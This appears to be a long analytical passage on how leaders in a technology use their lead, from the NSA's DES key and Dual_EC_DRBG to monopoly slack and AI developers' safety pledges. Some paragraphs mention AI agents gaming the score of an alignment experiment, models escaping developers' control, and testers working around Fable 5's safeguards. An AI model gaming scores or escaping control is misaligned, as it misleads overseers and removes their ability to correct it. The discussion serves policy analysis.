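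According to the NSA's history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A shorter key makes the cipher easier to break however good the S-boxes are, because an attacker can always try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the work.

Critics said in 1976 that a machine costing about $9 million could find a DES key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, found one with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second and took 56 hours, in which it went through about a quarter of the possible keys. The times below show how long it would have needed to try them all.

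| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, as the NSA wanted | 281 trillion | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits, as adopted | 72,000 trillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits, as IBM had planned | 18.4 million trillion | 6.6 years |

Six months later the EFF and volunteers around the world found another DES key in less than 23 hours (EFF, 1999). By then DES was in hundreds of products, including many sold outside the United States.

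Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) gives a kinder explanation from Richard George, who had helped evaluate DES for the NSA. He said the agency wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible and never expected people to use it for so long. There is some truth in the second claim, since the NSA proposed a more advanced replacement in 1987 and the banks asked it to leave DES alone because they had spent so much on it. But the first claim conflicts with the agency's own secret history, which records that the NSA asked for a 48-bit key. The agency had no reason to invent such an embarrassing request.

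### One agency with two jobs

The NSA's history records that its staff asked whether a public standard could resist everything except a massive search of the keys and still be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". The design fit that aim, because the strong S-boxes would leave a rival no shortcut and the key was short enough for the NSA, but very few other organisations, to afford a search in 1977. The compromise got worse every year because computers became cheaper while the key stayed the same length.

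When an agency that both protects and intercepts communications finds a weakness in a widely used system, it often has to choose between getting the weakness fixed to protect its own citizens and leaving it in place to read foreign messages. The staff who intercept messages can point to specific intelligence they would lose if it were fixed. The harm from leaving it in place is harder to show, since a bank may never find out that somebody has been reading its messages.

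NSA staff disagreed about whether to get involved in DES. Those on the interception side feared that foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists would adopt a good American encryption standard. The other side won partly because the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting telephone calls from the US government and defence companies on a large scale. Because a rival's spying had given the NSA a reason to help, DES is weaker evidence that a secure leader will protect others on its own initiative.

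Three later cases went in different directions:

- **The hash standard SHA.** A hash function reduces a file to a short fingerprint, and digital signatures depend on nobody being able to find two files with the same one. The NSA designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, which became a federal standard in 1993. In 1995 the government replaced it with a version that had one extra step, saying only that this corrected a flaw. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that worked on the original and not on the correction. Users got a better standard, though for three years other designers could not learn from the mistake.
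- **Crypto AG.** In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought this Swiss company, which sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries over the years. With the NSA's help, it sold many of them machines that the agencies could break. Germany left in the early 1990s and the CIA sold the business in 2018, according to an investigation that the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published in 2020. Governments were paying for protection and getting the opposite.
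- **Dual_EC_DRBG.** Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and NIST approved this way of generating them in 2006. It relied on two constants that the NSA had supplied without explaining how it had chosen them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever picked the constants could have kept a secret number that would predict all later output from a short sample. NIST told people to stop using the generator in 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked.

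Dual_EC_DRBG also shows why it is hard to stop others from exploiting a hidden weakness. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the same generator with Juniper's own constant. Outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced that constant, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. The intruder needed only a product already built around a generator that allowed for a secret number, not the NSA's own number.

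### The discoveries of 2026

RSA and the Diffie–Hellman key exchange still protect much of the internet, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such machines. Many of the new methods depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to find the point closest to a given position.

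In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in these methods that experts had missed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of the key. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview developed it in 60 hours of work with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after the paper was published, before anyone relied on it.

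On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices that came from an unreleased model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a much faster method for solving certain lattice problems on a future quantum computer. Before publication, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, an expert panel. The group found that the method does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main American standards based on lattices, though it expects the method to improve. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method weakens the mathematics behind the standards only slightly.

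Two days later, the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Even so, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the call for a faster change.

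Many people assumed the officials meant the lattice papers, and rumours spread that no encryption was safe. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had found separate weaknesses, which neither company has published. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) notes that, as of that date, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

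### When secrecy protects people

Keeping a weakness secret can protect users. HAWK was not in use, so publishing the attack put nobody at risk and saved people from adopting a weak standard. The unpublished discoveries concern systems that people already depend on, and publishing the details now might help attackers before users could change their software.

That argument works only if the holder tells somebody who can fix the problem and publishes once the danger has passed. In 2026 the companies told the government, and the government told operators to switch. IBM and the NSA did something similar when they strengthened the S-boxes of DES against an attack without explaining why, but they left other ciphers exposed to it. The argument does not apply to GCHQ's public-key methods, because they were for protecting messages, not breaking into them.

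| Discovery | Known in secret | Public | What the holder did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocks's version of RSA | 1973 | 1977 | Told allies but did not use it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | Strengthened DES against it |
| Flaw in the first SHA | By 1995 | 1998 | Replaced the standard |

These leads lasted from three to about sixteen years, and their holders had no good way to predict how long theirs would last. A plan that relied on keeping a weakness secret for a decade would have worked for differential cryptanalysis and failed for the flaw in SHA. AI makes it less likely that a weakness will stay secret for long. Anthropic's attack on HAWK needed one researcher and less than three days of a model's time, and anyone with a similar model could have found it.

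Partial secrecy has drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot check how serious the unpublished weaknesses are, and the few days of rumours in December showed how wrong their guesses can be. They have to trust the NSA, which has urged people to abandon the affected systems but would gain if foreign governments were slow to do so. If the companies eventually publish the details, users can check whether the advice was sound and whether it came in time.

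## Slack and safety across many firms with little competition

Firms with little competition often get less out of their workers and machines than they could. Economists have measured this many times. They have studied safety much less, and have found that accidents and deaths rose with competition in some industries and fell in others.

### Why owners accept waste

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein gave the name X-inefficiency to the gap between what a firm achieves and what it could achieve with the same resources. The replacement effect gives a monopolist a weaker reason to invent, but it doesn't explain this waste, because a dollar of unnecessary cost reduces a monopolist's profit by a dollar, as it would any other firm's.

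In *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, written in 1983, Farrell (2001) asks why a monopoly's owners would put up with slack. He answers that they cannot see how hard their managers look for savings. Suppose a manager must choose between two production techniques, each with an even chance of being cheap. A manager who guesses gets a cheap one half the time. A manager who makes the effort to test one, and switches if it is expensive, gets a cheap one three-quarters of the time. The owners see only the final cost, so to encourage testing they have to offer a bonus for low costs. Managers dislike gambling with their income, so the owners must also raise average pay. In Farrell's example, a manager who tests costs the owners about 2.1 times as much as one who guesses. If cheap techniques are rare and testing is harder, the owners would have to pay more than 4,000 times as much, so they let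 the manager guess.

A second firm with the same two techniques makes the manager's effort much easier to judge. If its manager finds a cheap technique and the first firm's manager does not, the first manager cannot have tested properly. The owners can therefore threaten a severe penalty for falling behind, which a diligent manager never incurs, and the two multiples drop to 1.65 and 2.7. A government that runs the only organisation of its kind has no such comparison, so it may struggle to tell whether a long period without accidents reflects good safety work or luck.

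Competition has a more mixed effect in other models. In Oliver Hart's (1983) model, owners run some firms and hired managers run others. When costs fall across the industry, the owner-run firms expand and push prices down, so the hired managers cannot relax and still meet their profit targets. In Klaus Schmidt's (1997) model, competition makes bankruptcy more likely, which frightens managers into working harder. But competition can also shrink the profit from a cost reduction, so owners may be less willing to pay for the effort.

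Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, explain why even a well-run monopolist might avoid changes. New methods often reduce output at first. When Japanese steelmakers adopted a better furnace in the 1950s and 1960s, their productivity fell by about 14 per cent at first and took three years to approach its old level. Suppose a firm loses 100 sales while it switches to a new method. A competitive firm that makes a profit of 1 on each sale gives up 100 in profit, while a monopolist that makes 20 gives up 2,000. The new method may still save both firms the same amount later.

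By the same reasoning, a monopolist would lose more profit than a competitive firm by stopping production for a safety review. However, a monopolist's customers may wait, while a competitive firm's customers may leave for good. The argument is strongest for output that a firm cannot sell later, such as a day's electricity.

### Companies protected from takeover

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied how managers behave when they are better protected from hostile takeovers, which are takeovers that managers oppose and after which they often lose their jobs. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. The researchers could therefore compare two New York factories, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other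 by one incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law. The factories faced the same local economy, and only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected.

They used about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1.3% |
| Office workers' wages | Up about 4% |
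| Yearly chance that a company closes or sells a plant | Down 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 9% |
| Yearly chance that it builds or buys a plant | Down 1.9 points, from an average of about 6.5% |
| Return on capital | Down 0.8 points, from an average of 21% |

The protected managers avoided difficult decisions about closing old plants and opening new ones. The companies did not grow overall, although the staff of their head offices and other support offices grew by about a tenth. This looks more like idleness than buildup, in the terms used for the historical cases.

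Productivity figures cannot show whether the slack harmed safety, because an extra inspector and an idle worker both raise costs without raising output. In the 1990s, NASA's reviewers mistakenly treated some of the Shuttle's duplicate checks as waste.

Later researchers have cast doubt on the method. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that 38 states had even stronger takeover laws until a 1982 Supreme Court decision. Many companies that Bertrand and Mullainathan counted as unprotected in the 1970s were therefore well protected. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for the legal background in re-examining seven effects that other studies had attributed to the later laws, four were no longer statistically significant.

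Legal scholars also argue that the laws added little because managers already had a stronger defence, the poison pill. The pill lets a company issue new shares to every shareholder except the bidder, which makes a takeover prohibitively expensive. Delaware's highest court approved it in 1985, three years before the state passed its takeover law.

Because states passed their laws in different years, the usual statistical method also sometimes compares companies newly covered by a law with companies that were already covered. This comparison is misleading if the earlier law was still changing the second group. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, used newer methods that avoid this problem and found little evidence of any consistent effect.

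Bertrand and Mullainathan studied protection from takeover, not from rival products. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied both in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* They found that performance fell after the antitakeover laws only in industries with little competition, where wages and overheads rose. This supports Hicks, but it relies on the same disputed laws.

### Iron-ore mines with a new rival

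Better evidence of slack comes from iron mines around the Great Lakes, which had supplied the region's steelmakers for nearly a century without foreign competition. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, shows how the cost of shipping protected them. In 1994, Brazilian ore sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, including $6.50 for shipping. Shipping it to Chicago would have cost $24.35, so Brazilian mines would have earned more there only if the price was above $55.88 (38.03 − 6.50 + 24.35). Local mines could therefore charge up to 47 per cent more than the European price without attracting Brazilian competition.

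Steel production collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic in the early 1980s. The price Brazilian iron ore mines received in Europe fell by more than a quarter, and they began offering ore in Chicago for less than the local mines charged. The American and Canadian mines then doubled their output per hour of work within a few years, after a decade in which it had hardly changed.

Schmitz traced most of the gain to changes in work rules. Machine operators had not been allowed to make simple repairs, and repair workers had close to thirty job categories, each with its own permitted tasks. A machine could stand idle while the right repair worker travelled to it. Repair staff made up about half the workforce at many mines. At the largest mine in Minnesota, their share fell to a quarter after the rules changed. Closing the worst mines and buying new technology explained very little of the improvement.

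José Galdón-Sánchez and Schmitz checked this against mines elsewhere in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*. Iron-ore producers around the Pacific, where steel production had hardly fallen, gained little in productivity, whereas most Atlantic producers doubled theirs. A worldwide improvement in mining is therefore unlikely to explain the change.

The old rules had wasted machine time as well as labour, so they were not just a way to make workers' jobs easier. Schmitz suggests that the groups could not agree on how to share the savings, or did not trust each other to keep a bargain. The threat of closure made agreement easier. A secure organisation may therefore leave an obvious fault uncorrected even when everyone could gain from fixing it. The study measured output, not accidents, so it does not show whether letting operators repair their own machines made the mines more or less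 dangerous.

Competition does not always bring more innovation. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared the patents and profit margins of 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. Patenting rose with competition at first, then fell as competition grew stronger. Their explanation was that firms with similar levels of technology innovate to escape competition, but a firm far behind has less reason to catch up if strong competition will take away its profit when it does.

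The result has not held up consistently. Juan Correa reanalysed the same data in 2012 and found that competition increased innovation before the early 1980s and made no clear difference afterwards. Aamir Hashmi (2013) studied American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. Even if the upside-down U holds for patents, it may not apply to safety work, which often produces nothing a firm can patent.

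### Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals

Electricity reforms around 2000 let researchers compare the safety of American nuclear reactors with and without a protected income. About half the reactors passed from regulated utilities, which could generally recover their costs from customers, to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

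The new owners had more to lose from a breakdown than a utility that could charge its costs to customers. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for a day produces 24,000 fewer megawatt-hours to sell. At a profit of $20 per megawatt-hour, the owner would lose $480,000, plus the cost of repairs.

But the improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method for emergency shutdowns. They found a much weaker effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. That leaves little evidence that market prices made reactors much safer, and no sign that they made reactors more dangerous.

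Hausman herself gives reasons not to rely on the market alone. Fires and shutdowns don't directly measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. The law limits what an owner has to pay after a disaster, and a plant about to close may not be worth repairing. The incentive to avoid a shutdown also depends partly on a regulator that can order one.

Two other studies concern the regulator. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety problems, even after allowing for many differences between plants. The reviews may have uncovered faults, but the plants may also have differed in ways the study did not account for. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that plants far from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors, so supervision can vary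 even between plants with the same rules and market. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, but Amore and colleagues estimate that this would prevent about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was strongest among smaller airlines. An airline short of money may put off maintenance or training, although bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents. Rose's result suggests that a comfortable income can protect safety, but it does not show that extra money would make an already rich airline safer.

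For hospitals, the kind of competition seems to matter more than the amount. In 2006 the English health service began letting patients choose their hospital, while the government fixed the price of each treatment. Hospitals could not attract patients with lower prices, so they had to offer something better. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many potential competitors to those with few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where there was more competition, and spending did not rise.

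Part of their evidence came from heart-attack patients, who usually do not choose a hospital because an ambulance takes them to the nearest one. Allyson Pollock and colleagues had objected to similar research in 2011 for this reason. The result makes sense only if competing for other patients leads hospitals to improve their management or care in general, which is plausible but harder to prove.

An earlier reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts with health authorities and negotiated their prices. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that hospitals with more competition shortened their waiting times but had more deaths after heart attacks. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but death rates were not public for most of the period. The hospitals appear to have shortened waiting times at the expense of quality of care that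 buyers could not see.

In Spence's model, a monopolist also chooses quality according to what buyers will pay for, so dangers that buyers cannot see are a problem with or without competition. A monopolist has less need to cut hidden safety work to win customers, but it may have little reason to add any. The most important danger from nuclear reactors is hidden from the market even when every small fault is recorded.

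### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft was a dominant firm that did stop for safety. In 2001 an American appeals court upheld a ruling that it had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, more than 90 per cent of which ran Windows. A former employee wrote in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that security had been a low priority.

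In July 2001, a self-spreading program called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Another, Nimda, followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised businesses hit by both to look at web-server software from other companies. Microsoft had a monopoly on the desktop, but its server customers could switch to Linux or Unix, and most websites already ran on a free rival, Apache.

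Some of the pressure came from inside Microsoft. The company's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) reports that engineers had already held a smaller "stand down" to fix faults in .NET, its software for building applications. In December 2001 one of them spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the chairman, and gave him a book on writing secure code. Gates read it within days. On 15 January 2002 he told all employees to put security ahead of new features.

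In February the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system. More than 8,500 engineers took security training and searched millions of lines of existing code for flaws. Gates said that Microsoft had expected the work to take 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million (InternetNews, *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*). Most of the cost was the engineers' time (Fisher, 2002, *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*). Microsoft also postponed the new system, which went on sale in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003.

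The sum was large for a code review but little more than 1 per cent of Microsoft's profit that year. *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, repeats an employee's unconfirmed estimate that each major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million. If that estimate is right, the review would have recovered its cost by preventing about a hundred such flaws. Stopping was also cheaper for Microsoft than it would be for the operator of a mine or a reactor, because customers could keep buying the existing versions of Windows during the review.

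The results were real but limited. *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push* (Fisher, 2002) reports that in September 2002 customers gave Microsoft credit but said it still had much to do. The following January, the Slammer worm spread around the world in minutes through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The company had released a fix six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a Windows flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, so the review had missed it.

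Microsoft's engineers later reported that Windows Server 2003 needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 had over a similar period. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look, but a drop that large probably reflects some improvement. In 2004 Microsoft made security reviews a regular part of developing its main products.

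The stand-down shows that a very profitable firm can halt the work of thousands of engineers when no law or court order requires it. It is weaker evidence that a monopolist will do so without pressure, because the attacks had embarrassed Microsoft. The work also began with the next version of its server system, where it had strong rivals. Windows XP, which most home users were buying, had gone on sale three months before Gates's memo. Microsoft did not turn on XP's built-in firewall by default until an update in August 2004, a year after Blaster.

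## How an AI developer's lead differs from the past cases

The United States had four years alone with the atomic bomb, and AT&T had decades with the telephone network. A leading AI developer would probably have months. But it could put a new system to use almost at once, and its own AI could do part of the safety work. Some developers also say safety is central to their work. The most detailed record of a developer holding back a powerful model comes from Anthropic, which had close rivals at the time, so the record is only partial evidence of how a developer without close rivals would act.

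### Copying, repair and theft

The American atomic stockpile grew slowly at first, largely because the plants that supplied it took years to build and repair. An AI developer can run many copies of a model the same day it finishes training, on the computers that trained it. The developer could therefore turn a lead into money or military power much sooner, which makes buildup more tempting.

Copying also makes repairs quicker. The safety kits for the Goldsboro bombs did not reach the Air Force in time, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace every copy within hours. But any fault its testers missed will be in every copy.

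Keeping the technology in storage gives less protection than it did with early atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that an AI model could cause a catastrophe during training or while only its developer is using it, for instance if staff misuse it or it escapes their control. Withholding a model from the public therefore removes only some of the danger. To remove the rest, the developer would have to stop using the model itself, a much greater sacrifice than storing a bomb's nuclear core separately.

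A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could end an AI developer's lead overnight. According to a RAND report cited in Anthropic (2026), security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A developer that expects to lose its lead this way has less reason to plan a long pause.

### A lead of a few months

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This is a rough figure from late 2025. One company's lead over its American rivals may be even shorter.

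Much of the safety work in the historical cases took longer than six months. NASA, for example, needed 32 months after Challenger. Microsoft's review of its server software took about two months, so a developer may have time to search for familiar kinds of fault. It is less likely to have time for research whose length nobody can predict.

A short lead at least leaves little time for good habits to decay. The Air Force's handling of nuclear weapons got worse over about fifteen years, as experienced people left. An AI developer is more likely to rush than to lose expertise in this way.

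### AI systems that do alignment research

Six months might be enough if AI systems did most of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, much as people would have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in seven days. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude then worked for five more days, or 800 hours across all the agents, and reached 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000.

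The models in the experiment were small. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also found ways to game the score, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026). A leading developer that relied on such research would have to use part of its lead to check the results.

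In August Anthropic described a second experiment, in which Claude trained other models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. These results make it more plausible that a short lead could be enough.

But the same systems also speed up work on more powerful models. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. In one regular test, Claude has to speed up the program that trains a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, and in April Anthropic's best model made it about 52 times as fast. How much safety work gets done therefore depends on what the company tells its AI systems to do.

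Companies may well not put most of their AI workers on alignment. AI companies already employ many very capable human researchers, most of whom work on making models more powerful. If a company assigned its AI workers in the same way, only a few would work on alignment, and a rival a few months behind would give the company the same reason it has now to keep making its models more powerful.

A company could reply that today's models are not yet dangerous enough to justify more alignment research, and that it will change its priorities when they are. It may be sincere, but it would have to make the change just when its systems were becoming most valuable. A better reply is that a small share might be enough. If AI multiplies a company's research effort by a hundred and 5 per cent still goes to alignment, the company will do a hundred times as much alignment research. But its other research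 will also have grown a hundredfold, so alignment would keep up only if it benefits more from the extra labour or turns out to be the easier problem.

### A stated purpose and an uncertain lead

Anthropic calls reducing the risks from its models "a top priority". Of the past holders, the NSA came closest to existing for protection, but it also had the job of reading foreign messages, so it asked for a shorter DES key. An AI developer that wants to reduce risks but also has to sell its models and stay ahead of competitors has a similar conflict.

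A stated purpose still gives employees and outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Anthropic's rules require it to show at least 200 employees its full reports on the risks of its models, and those employees could object if the public versions were misleading. AT&T's critics had nothing like this. On balance, the stated purpose makes safety work somewhat more likely.

Like the United States in 1949, a leading AI developer may not know how far ahead it is. AI companies can test each other's released models but not their unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A developer that can't rule out a rival having such a model will probably assume it has less time than it does. Secrecy also removes the calming effect that a large, visible lead has in theoretical models of races.

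### One Western project instead of several

Merging the West's AI projects would change the incentives again. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if only one Western project were building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

They expect less domestic racing, though perhaps not much less. Teams inside the project could still compete, and the government could instead restrain several companies through regulation.

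The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power would speed up the American side, and a larger lead would let it go more slowly later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or even blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. The merged American project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. The paper's tentative best guess is that the race with China would probably intensify.

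Even a larger lead might not produce a pause. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that slowing down at the crucial time might be politically harder for the government if it had created the project to beat China. NASA's promises of frequent Shuttle flights similarly made delays hard to defend.

A single project would also concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor and would work closely with the US government, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose malpractice. This would make it harder to tell whether the project was using its lead for safety or only claiming to. The owners in Farrell's model of monopoly slack have the same problem, because they have no second firm to compare theirs with. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but they are very unsure.

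### Rules that would bind the holder in advance

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. Five of them bear directly on how the project would use its time:

- **Pause protocols** set levels of risk at which work must stop. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and each new stage would need a positive argument that it was safe.
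- **A board of technical experts** would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model.
- **Auditors and a risk team** would work separately from the people responsible for managing the risks.
- **Reporting channels** would carry warnings and dissent to the top. One precedent is an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
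- **A plan for automated research** would limit what AI researchers could do without approval and set out how to use them for safety.

The other two features are a division to plan for diplomatic crises and a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements.

Several of these measures resemble what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and the Drell Panel recommended for NASA and the nuclear weapons programme. Those recommendations came decades into each programme, and in NASA's case after two crews had been lost, so adopting them at the start would be an improvement. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks the project's leaders should be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely.

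Getting a powerful project to obey such rules is harder than writing them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful. Civilian custody of the atomic bomb is a partly encouraging precedent, because it lasted through the monopoly and weakened only when the demand for readiness grew. The rules for an AI project would have to survive similar pressure, possibly within months.

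### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a voluntary public commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards for the next level of capability in place in time.

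The pledge had some effect. To comply with it, Anthropic developed better filters for requests that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it began applying stricter safeguards in May 2025. It says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the unconditional pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

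The company gave three further reasons. First, it could not always tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and by the time a longer laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible without help from governments or other companies.

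The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety pledges are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Semafor quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

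The decision shows that a developer may rewrite a promise to stop when keeping it starts to look like a disadvantage. A promise about how to use a future lead could be rewritten for the same reason. Since both sides name competition as a cause, the decision does not show what Anthropic would do without rivals.

The new policy contains such a promise. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would then delay development and release as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

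This is very close to what Aschenbrenner's and Greenblatt's plans assume a leader will do, but the conditions are strict. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that the company will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies. The clause does not require a delay if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July but kept the promise, and it added that it might pause in other circumstances.

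### What Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was the first major model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers that Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public.

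| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Gave its staff an early version, on the day the new policy took effect |
| 7 April | Announced the model and gave it to about 50 organisations to find and fix flaws in their software |
| 2 June | Began adding about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with new safeguards |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company offered the first group of partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

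Anthropic also used the nine weeks between the announcement and the public release to improve its safeguards. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and pass risky ones on hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although a British government institute had made some progress towards one. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

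Anthropic's decision to withhold its model is evidence that a developer will delay a valuable product for safety. No disaster or court order forced the decision, and Anthropic says its own policy did not require it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, points out that the company could have used the model's hacking abilities itself and chose not to. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has likewise given only vetted users unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities.

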